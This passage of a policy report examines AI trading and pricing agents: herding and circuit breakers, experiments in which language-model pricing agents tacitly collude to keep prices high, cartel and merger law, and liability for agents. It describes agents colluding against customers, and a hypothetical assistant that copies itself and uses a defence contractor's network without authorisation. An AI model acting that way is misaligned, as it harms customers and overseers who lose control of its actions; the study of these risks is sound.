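| 2 | 3.60% | 3.00% |
| 3 | 4.88% | 3.50% |
| 4 | 5.90% | 3.75% |
| 5 | 6.72% | 3.88% |
| 6 | 7.38% | 3.94% |
| Limit | 10% | 4% |

Suppose a 2% shock sets off a series of falls, each r times the size of the one before. The market passes the 7% circuit breaker in the sixth round if r is 0.8, but the total fall stays below 4% if r is 0.5. The threshold is about 0.71, so a modest change in how similarly agents behave can determine whether trading halts. If r reaches 1, the falls no longer shrink and their sum has no limit.

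AI agents could raise r because many may run on the same few language models, read the same news and reach the same conclusion, even though their principals are rivals. They would also act faster. The five rounds between the shock and the halt give people five minutes if each round takes a minute, but only five seconds if each takes a second. Agents that buy when prices fall would lower r, so a market needs traders with different strategies as well as limits on each trader.

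A halt helps only if something changes while trading is stopped. In the example, the market closes for 15 minutes during the fall. If r is still 0.8 when trading resumes, the market falls another 2.6%, to 10% below its starting point. If investors use the pause to check the news and r drops to 0.5, the total fall is about 8%.

Herding can occur without AI. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how funds cutting their debts helped push up French borrowing costs during the autumn. Little of this spread to British government bonds. In cryptocurrency markets, where exchanges have no common circuit breaker, a price fall on 10 October 2025 led trading platforms to close, within a day, more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money, and the forced sales pushed prices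 down further.

### The Bank of England's warnings in 2026

In April, the Bank of England said it was testing the risk of AI herding, with a focus on behaviour that could amplify a selloff (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, explained the risk to other central bankers in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make a crisis worse, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

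Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". If an agent sent 100,000 orders a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each, approving them would take 833 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time employees. Approval can fail even for a single order. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and entered an order for $444 billion. The software showed 711 warnings, and the trader dismissed them without having to read them all. Automatic controls blocked more than half of the order, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

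People can still set the limits within which an agent trades, much as a commander sets a munition's area and flight time. Breeden asked what to do if each firm's limits hold and the market still goes wrong. She raised, as a research question, whether safeguards such as circuit breakers or kill switches could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulated markets that could show which features of agents cause herding. The same work could test whether agents' objectives can include market stability.

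Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, argued more broadly in an essay on 30 September that society should "unequivocally" keep the ability to intervene in AI systems and set their boundaries (quoted in Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). He proposed starting with rigorous tests of new models rather than with regulation. Regulators could then gradually turn the test results into standards for finance. Bailey was writing about the most advanced AI models in general, although the headline of Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026) could suggest a plan for halting markets. Earlier that month, the British government had rejected a general power to shut AI down because the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

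Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, the ability to buy and sell quickly without moving the price much. They could also collude, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Monsters in the deep?* (Global Trading) reported that Hall had raised similar concerns in 2024 and warned that heads of trading would have to answer for their systems. But in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons).

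The committee as a whole took a middle position in late November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thought the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The committee also warned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended. Aligning each agent better with its principal would not solve that problem, because the principal may want to sell early in a panic.

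### How soon the danger may arrive

Many traders think such warnings are premature. The traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep people in the job for some time. A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October partly supports them. According to Business Quarter, 46% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers the whole financial industry, however, and the figures do not show how many of these agents trade rather than, for example, answer customers' questions or process claims.

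The traders may be right about the next year or two, since Knight's loss gives firms good reason to be careful. But neither that loss nor the Flash Crash required an agent with broad autonomy, and firms could hand over decisions one at a time, first when to trade and later what to trade. The existing checks are worth enforcing however soon firms do this. Whether markets also need a new kill switch for AI depends much more on that timing, and on how much harm the switch itself might do.

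### The harm that halts can do

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes, then reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed, and the market closed. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before an expected halt stops them. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which left little room for buyers to return.

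American exchanges studied their own halts of March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect. Their thresholds are further apart, and investors had known the rules for years. AI agents might change this result, because an agent that anticipates others' responses would be good at predicting a halt and selling before it. It might also profit from causing one, for example by betting on the panic that would follow and then pushing the index down the last half percent.

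Pausing trading in individual shares can also disrupt trading in other assets. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. Traders could not value a fund when the shares inside it had stopped trading, so they were reluctant to buy it, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. A halt can also force people who need cash immediately, such as a fund manager who must repay a loan that day, to sell in markets that are still open.

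A kill switch that stopped only AI agents could also deepen a fall in prices by removing agents that were buying, as happened when firms' programs stopped in the Flash Crash. Stopping only the agents that share a faulty model would be safer, but regulators would first need to know which ones do. Europe's algorithm codes identify each firm's program but not the language model underneath it. A register of the models behind trading agents would cost far less than a market-wide switch, and it would also show how many traders are likely to react to the next shock in the same way.

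## Preventing collusion and dominance by AI sellers

Trading agents endanger a market when they all react to the same news. Pricing agents can harm customers less visibly, if each keeps its price high for as long as the others do. Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the sellers never agreed to it, and they call a price above the competitive level *supracompetitive*. A firm can also escape competition by beating every rival until it has the market to itself, and both this and tacit collusion can be legal.

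### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods at the same cost, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit M, and each earns M/n a round. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest takes nearly all of M for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and from then on nobody earns anything. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the price up is at least as good as undercutting when

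(M/n)/(1−δ) ≥ M, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

The price war doesn't have to last for ever. Undercutting brings an immediate gain of M(n−1)/n, and each round of the war costs the cheat M/n, so a war of k rounds is enough if

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ n − 1.

At a discount factor of 0.95, two rounds of punishment deter cheating between two sellers, and five rounds deter it among five.

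Fast pricing makes these thresholds easy to meet. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997, which by the formula could sustain collusion among more than 3,000 sellers. Collusion on that scale doesn't happen in practice, because sellers also have to settle on a price, notice who has cut it and expect the others to respond. The key question about AI agents is therefore whether they can do this without talking to each other.

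### Experiments with pricing agents

The first clear evidence that they can came from simple learning programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two programs compete in a simulated market by a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged in the last round and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, 3,375 cells in all. A cell held the program's estimate of the long-run profit from that price. After each round the program updated one cell:

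new value = (1−α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row).

Here α is the learning rate, and δ was 0.95. The programs knew nothing about the market at the start and could not communicate. They began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to those with the highest estimates.

The pricing programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competitive sellers. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. Programs with no memory, which could not punish price cuts, made only modest gains. Lowering δ, the weight the programs placed on future profits, to 0.35 reduced the gain from over 80% to 16%, roughly as the theory predicts.

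A typical pair needed about 850,000 rounds of learning to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day, although prices began to rise much earlier. Few firms would pay for that much random pricing, so for some years sceptics could treat the result as a curiosity.

Language models removed this obstacle because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that its competitor was a computer.

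The researchers ran each version of the instructions 21 times, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. The version that warned the agent against actions that undermine profitability brought profits close to the monopoly level. Prices were markedly lower under the other version, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. In this market, the competitive price is about 1.47 times cost and the monopoly price about 1.93 times, so customers pay 31% more under full collusion. A shopkeeper could cause much of that increase by including the warning about profitability instead of the point about lower prices, though both look innocent.

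The agents sometimes wrote in their notes about the danger of a price war. To test whether such remarks affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set a higher price. The researchers also found prices above the competitive level with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

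DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved differently when Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with it in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Under the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second version, the average price was below the competitive level.

### Markets of unlike agents

Both agents in these experiments usually ran on the same model with the same instructions, whereas real competitors differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested one difference at a time, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

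| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full market data, one with less | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the agents had different goals or information, and it almost disappeared with five sellers. A difference in model size had little effect on it, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

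A mixture of suppliers gives less protection. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) filled four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four companies. Markets of Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, because the agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. On average, mixed markets were no less collusive than uniform ones, and adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, increased collusion. This result gives regulators little reason to expect that competition between AI companies will keep shop prices down.

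Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the way a firm connects a model to its market can determine whether prices become competitive. Agents that received rivals' past prices and posted a new price every round could keep prices high even when customers bought only from the cheapest seller. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents instead periodically received a summary of their own profits and responded with a range of prices and probabilities.

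### Whether the agents really punish

High prices might persist because a rival would punish any cut, or because the agents misunderstand their market. To distinguish between these explanations, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next move in the two markets.

Tran and Yu tested nine untrained language models in pricing games, and only one, GPT-5.2, punished a rival for cutting its price. Even GPT-5.2's prices resembled a cartel's in only two of eight sessions. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Tran and Yu also trained small models against a rival that copied their prices. These models learned to keep prices at the monopoly level but did not punish price cuts themselves.

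These results are compatible with those of Fish and colleagues. An agent that expects a price war will avoid cutting its price even if no war would follow. Customers pay the same high price whether or not the other agents would actually punish a cut, but this affects how long the price lasts. A single competitor can profit by cutting its price if the others don't punish it. If they do, it will lose money, and the high price may last until someone outside the market intervenes.

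### German petrol stations

Field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might have adopted the software because its market was already changing, so they also used adoption across its parent company to isolate the software's effect.

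Adopting pricing software raised profit margins only at gas stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did, according to Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper. This makes it less likely that margins rose without collusion, simply because the software was better at judging what drivers would pay. In that case, stations with no competitors should have gained as well.

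The 28% increase was in margins, not prices. For a station that earns 8 cents a litre, it amounts to about 2 cents, which a driver would hardly notice but adds up to a lot of money across a country. The study covers software in use at the time, which probably had little in common with a language model, and it cannot show whether the programs punished price cuts.

### The gap in cartel law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices", which require some contact between the firms. If two sellers agree to fix prices and use software to do it, both laws apply. American prosecutors convicted an online poster seller of this in 2015. But if two agents separately learn to keep prices high, there is no agreement to prosecute. The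 US Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful".

Courts have good reason to require an agreement, since no judge could sensibly order a petrol station owner to ignore the price across the road. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against "unfair methods of competition", and it used this power against four makers of petrol additives whose practices kept prices high. An appeals court rejected its order in 1984 because the agency had shown neither an agreement nor conduct that lacked a legitimate business reason.

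The argument that a remedy is impossible is weaker when software sets prices, because an engineer can remove a rival's price from a program's inputs, whereas a human owner can't be made to forget it. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival's price cut, whether or not the sellers had an agreement. But a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does, so a badly drafted ban could protect high prices.

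For now, prosecutors are warning companies not to blame their software. Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official, said in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Such warnings may encourage firms to examine their agents, but they do not make tacit collusion a crime.

### Rules on shared pricing software

The law is easier to apply when competitors use the same pricing service. In a hub-and-spoke cartel, rivals coordinate through a common partner without dealing with each other directly. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that a software supplier can become such a hub, with the firms that adopt its product as the spokes.

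The leading case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement the department announced in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' current non-public data to set rents, and RealPage may train its models only on data at least a year old.

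The states told a court in September 2026 that their own claims survived the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In July a Tennessee judge let five attorneys general seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents, because deals with private plaintiffs already covered those claims (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). A court in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 date for a jury trial in a related case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

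California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy is illegal, and so is coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case to trial, since plaintiffs no longer have to present facts at the outset that tend to rule out independent action. Two shops whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would not break this law without a conspiracy or coercion.

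New York went further in one industry with a law that bans landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them. The law took effect in December 2025 and is the first of its kind in any state, according to Multifamily Dive. The state argues that landlords create a hub-and-spoke arrangement merely by using the software's recommendations, MLex reported in *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). RealPage, which is challenging the law, replied that recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law, finding the company "marginally" likely to win on that point (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). New York asked the judge to reconsider, and in late October RealPage was urging the court to stand by its ruling (Law360's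 *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

If that reasoning stands, it could limit any American law that restricts what pricing software may recommend. Disclosure rules look safer. In October 2025, according to the law firm Clark Hill, another judge of the same court dismissed a free-speech challenge to a separate New York law that requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

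Terziev and Gulker (2026) want fewer such laws. In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, they argue that vague and fragmented legislation leaves software companies and landlords unsure what they may do. Their concern about clarity is reasonable, since a landlord who operates in ten states may face ten definitions. But the settlement's ban on confidential data is already a narrow rule, and it doesn't stop agents from colluding by reading public prices.

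### Remedies that do not need an agreement

Telling an agent not to collude is the simplest remedy, but it works poorly. Garra found that a warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave agents a written anti-collusion constitution and found no reliable improvement.

A *governance graph* worked much better. This is a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the evidence that moves it between states, the penalty that follows, and how the firm can return to good standing. One program checks the market for signs of collusion, and another applies the penalties and keeps a permanent log. In 90 simulated markets under each set of rules, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The agents still chose their own output, so the improvement came from the penalties and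 the public rules. However, the enforcer could see every decision in a market that the researchers had built. A real regulator has to estimate what competition would have looked like, and will sometimes punish honest sellers.

Garra tested two other remedies, one of which charged each agent the damages it could expect to pay. These rose with the overcharge and brought prices close to the competitive level. In American private lawsuits, a cartel pays three times the harm it causes, so overcharging stops being profitable once the chance of paying exceeds one in three. But tacit collusion is legal, so legislators would have to change the law before sellers could owe damages for it.

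The other remedy, adding a third seller that chose its prices at random, had the strongest effect. Governments can't add such a seller to every market, but they can make it easier for new competitors to enter, and they can keep a public supplier in markets where few private ones survive.

Certification would check an agent before or during use. In 2024, Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed an audit that uses the seller's own data. For each price the agent charged, the auditor estimates whether another price would have earned more against the rivals' actual prices. Two sellers who both charge the monopoly price fail, because each could have earned more by undercutting the other. Bichler and colleagues offer theoretical support for the case where goods are identical, noting that pricing programs that miss no such gains end up charging close to cost. But an incompetent agent would also fail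 the audit, and a certificate would be little evidence of how an agent behaves after its owner changes a sentence in its instructions. Certification remains a proposal, and for language models it would have to cover the model, the instructions, the data and how they work together.

### Telling collusion from ordinary parallel pricing

Competing sellers often charge similar prices for harmless reasons, which an investigator has to rule out before accusing anyone of collusion. Each of the steps below can produce a false positive. They start with public data and end with evidence that investigators can get only with a legal order.

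1. **Compare prices with costs.** A margin far above that in similar markets is a reason to look further. It can also come from a shortage, a better product or a badly set agent. One small model that Tran and Yu tested priced far above the monopoly level and earned less than a competitive seller would have.
2. **Check whether prices move together** after allowing for shared costs such as crude oil or wages. They will often do so without collusion. In the pricing game of Tran and Yu, a seller that only maximises its current profit still follows 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut.
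3. **Find out when each seller adopted its software,** and compare markets where all, some or none did. Firms may adopt software just as demand rises, so the investigator should look for adoptions decided elsewhere, such as at a parent company's headquarters.
4. **Force a price cut in a copy of the market.** If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that only maximises current profit will drop by 0.05 to 0.08. A cut of 0.18 or more suggests punishment, especially if it makes the first seller's cut unprofitable. But a shop with an old promise to match any competitor's price would respond in the same way.
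5. **Change something that should not matter.** Multiplying every price and cost by ten, as if the currency had changed, should leave a real cartel's relative margin alone. If the margin changes, the agent is probably following a crude habit. The test cannot confirm collusion, since a competitive seller also passes it.
6. **Search for an agreement.** Contracts, messages, instructions to the agents and flows of confidential data show whether cartel law applies. Two firms with the same supplier may still have separate data and settings, so a shared supplier alone is weak evidence.

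The fourth step requires the agents' models, instructions and stored notes, which firms may not have kept. It also requires many repetitions, because identical runs can produce different answers. When Tran and Yu compared two identical copies of a market with no forced cut, the answers matched in only 23% to 45% of calls to OpenAI's models over the internet, compared with 94% to 98% of calls to models they ran themselves.

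False positives matter because most markets are probably innocent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a test flags 90% of them and 10% of the others. It will flag 45 collusive markets and 95 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of accusations based on it would be wrong. Applying a second test with the same error rates to the flagged markets would leave about 40 collusive markets and 10 innocent ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Steps 1 and 2 don't meet that condition, because a single shortage can make prices both high and parallel, and this makes Step 4 much more valuable.

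### Mergers

Merger control deals with tacit collusion more directly than any other part of competition law, because an authority can block a merger that would make coordination easier, without having to prove that anyone has coordinated. American agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market with five equal sellers scores 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of them merge, the score rises to 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800. The agencies' 2023 guidelines presume harm when a merger raises the score by more than 100 to a level above 1,800, so this merger would face a challenge.

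The experiments suggest that the agencies are right to worry about such mergers. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, the overcharge rose from 3% with five AI sellers to 11% with four and 36% with three. The experiments also suggest that reviewers should ask whether a merger would make firms' pricing goals more alike. However, merger law applies only when firms combine. If four of five competitors switch to the same pricing agent, their market may become much more collusive with no merger to review.

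### When one AI-run firm wins

Suppose an AI-run firm outcompetes everyone. It makes a product for $7 that costs its rivals $10, sells it for $9, and has the market to itself two years later. It then raises the price to $15.

American law offers no remedy for this. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but allows it to win one through a better product or shrewder management, and a lawful monopolist may charge what it likes. Predatory pricing is illegal only if the price is below cost and the firm is likely to recover its losses later, and $9 is above cost. In the EU, the firm would have a special duty not to harm the remaining competition, and Article 102 also forbids dominant firms from charging unfair prices. Authorities rarely bring unfair-pricing cases because they would have to decide what price is fair.

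The usual defence of this tolerance is that a price of $15 attracts new competitors. A fast pricing agent weakens that defence. If the agent can drop its price to $9 within minutes of a competitor's arrival, a company with costs of $10 can foresee the loss and will stay away. The agent may never have to make the cut, and every price it charges is above its own cost.

Authorities can act when an AI-run firm does more than compete on price and quality. They can block it from buying rivals, or prosecute it for tying up suppliers and customers with exclusive contracts. But such cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court ruled against the company nearly four years later, in August 2024. An AI-run firm that started with 5% of a stable market and doubled its sales every year would have 80% after four years.

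Some countries can intervene without proving that anyone broke the law. After a market investigation, British authorities can order changes wherever they find that competition is not working, and in 2009 they used this power to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. Germany gave its cartel office a similar power in 2023, after complaints about fuel prices. As a last resort, the office can break up a dominant firm. Such powers could be used against a lawful AI monopoly or tacit collusion. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large online platforms in advance, but it would probably not cover a firm that dominated the market for car parts.

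No AI-run firm is close to that position yet, given the losses in the trials described earlier, where AI ran real businesses. The greater difficulty may be political, because customers enjoy lower prices while the firm grows, and an authority that stepped in then would have to explain why they should pay more. By the time the price reaches $15, the rivals' factories and staff may be gone, and breaking up the firm may not bring them back if every part of it runs on the same agent.

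## Assigning identity, liability and legal status

A fine or a damages award restrains an AI agent's owner only if a court can find the owner and the owner can pay. When an agent harms a stranger, the court first has to establish which agent acted and on whose behalf. It then applies a rule about who must pay, and the victim has to collect the money. Delaware may let AI agents run companies that can be sued in their own names, while several other American states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood.

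### Working out which agent acted

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends many small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent calling itself a version of the assistant approved the connection, but nobody admits to running that agent, and the small agents shut down months ago.

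It's hard to say how many agents took part. If we count by model, the assistant and its copies are one agent, although a user could give two copies opposite goals. If we count by running copy, there are 18, although all 18 served the same goal and switching one off would hardly affect the rest. Updates also make it hard to identify an agent. If a developer replaces the model overnight but keeps the account, memory and instructions, a court that had suspended "the agent" would have to decide whether the suspension still applied. This legal question rarely arises with people, because each person has one body.

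Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification ties each AI agent's actions to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. *Thick* identification sorts the agents into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects the agents whose behaviour it is meant to change. They think the law needs both, because agents will make many decisions that no person reviews.

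One proposal is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate to have legal effect, which would let a court identify the human owners directly. Its AI manager could give other agents narrow permissions, for example to order stock worth up to $500.

Thick identity would have to develop by itself. An A-corp would own the money and compute that its agents need, so a manager that gave broad powers to agents with different goals would risk losing both. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act as coherent units that respond to the threat of damages as ordinary companies do.

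This process might work for small, frequent harms, but an A-corp could cause a disaster long before competition eliminated it. Competition would also favour companies with coherent goals, even if those goals were harmful. An agent that breaks into a network also has no reason to present its certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discuss legal mandates.

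The theory also assumes that agents have goals stable enough for penalties to influence. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which language models behave like the rational agents of economics textbooks, but also work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable. They point out that even if an agent is optimising something, nobody can be sure what. Until that changes, a penalty is more likely to influence the owner than the agent.

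### Tying the agent to a principal

Agency law covers people who agree to act on behalf of others and under their control. It does not treat programs as agents, but Kolt uses it to identify questions that AI agents raise about authority, loyalty and delegation.

Suppose a shop limits its buyer to orders of up to $10,000, and the buyer signs one for $50,000. If the buyer is a person, and the shop had led the supplier to believe that the buyer could sign, the contract binds the shop, but the shop can sue the buyer for exceeding instructions. If the buyer is an AI agent, the contract can still bind the shop, since nearly every American state has a statute that recognises contracts made by software even if nobody reviewed them, but the shop can't sue the agent. Unlike an AI agent, a human agent who injures someone is also personally liable, which gives the human a reason to refuse a dangerous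 order.

Kolt doubts that the usual forms of supervision will make up for this, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible to outsiders and assign liability for what they do.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current protocols can prove that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but cannot show who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act. The paper proposes a register that links every agent to at least one identified legal person, with rules that software checks before each act.

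A company would register its agent, name the person or firm responsible for it, and state what the agent may do. The agent would receive a credential, and banks, exchanges and online shops would refuse to deal with agents that had none. Investigators would use the credential to find the responsible party after an accident. The registrar could also cancel the credential, which would cut the agent off from legitimate business without anyone having to find the servers it ran on. If an agent copied itself without permission, the copies would have no credential.

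Such a register would work rather like number plates on cars. It would identify careless owners, but criminals could steal a credential or pay someone to lend their name. It would not stop an agent that never needs a bank or a shop, such as one that copies itself from computer to computer.

Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes that gives another reason to tell machines apart. In the model, AI can produce either goods for people or more AI, and some "mutant" machines multiply faster than others. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish the mutants from well-functioning machines, the mutants take over, and eventually the whole economy produces AI for AI and nothing for people. No real economy is close to this, but the model shows how prices alone could fail to keep out harmful agents.

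Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure would give AI agents a reason to behave well. One possibility is to require agents to register and to hold assets that a court can seize. If every registered agent had to keep $1 million in a frozen account, victims could collect up to that amount even if the owner had disappeared. The threat of losing the money might also influence the agent if it needed the money for its goal.

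### Choosing a liability rule

A firm pays for harm under *negligence* only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under *strict liability* it pays even if it was careful. *Punitive damages* are added to compensation. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but economists also see them as a way to make up for harms that go unpunished.

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent run a chemical plant, and the agent has a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm. Tests and safety controls costing $200,000 would cut that chance to 1%. This would prevent $1 million of expected harm, five times the cost, so the firm ought to adopt them. But only half of such harms lead to compensation, because some victims cannot prove what happened or which agent was at fault.

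Under strict liability, care reduces the firm's expected payments by 1% × 50% × $100 million, or $500,000. This is half the true benefit, but still enough to justify the cost of care. If courts doubled the damages to make up for the half of cases they miss, care would save the firm the full $1 million. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so care removes the whole expected payment of 2% × 50% × $100 million, which is also $1 million.

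Negligence looks good in this example because the court knows exactly what the firm should have done, which courts often will not know in cases involving AI agents. A judge can check whether a firm ran a well-known safety test, but cannot easily tell whether it should have used a different training method or given the agent fewer powers. Negligence also gives a firm that runs each agent carefully no reason to run fewer of them. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every harm, so it has a reason to run fewer agents and to take precautions that no court would think of.

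The main objection to strict liability is that it may discourage useful agents along with dangerous ones. Blycha and colleagues warn that liability could become an obstacle to using AI agents if firms have no practical way to manage the risk, such as insurance. A hospital that saved many lives with an agent would pay for all the harm the agent caused but receive only a small part of the benefit.

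Any rule also has to specify who pays. The chemical firm decides how much authority to give the agent, while the developer can retrain the model. If only the firm is liable, the developer has less reason to fix a flaw that affects thousands of customers, although some of them will demand repairs or leave. If both are liable and can divide the cost by contract, each has a reason to act. However, a small customer may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

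Punitive damages might also help with disasters too expensive for anyone to pay for. Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award them in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose one kind of failure causes $1 million of harm in 999 of 1,000 cases and a $10 billion disaster in the other. Spreading the cost of the disaster over the smaller cases adds about $10 million to each. Firms would then pay that cost before the disaster rather than go bankrupt afterwards.

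But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so even this award would be in doubt.

### Current law in Europe and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and, unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

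Blycha and colleagues note that courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A developer therefore can't escape liability just because an agent learned dangerous behaviour later, while still under the developer's control. But developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded that defence. Developers of misaligned agents would have a strong reason to use it.

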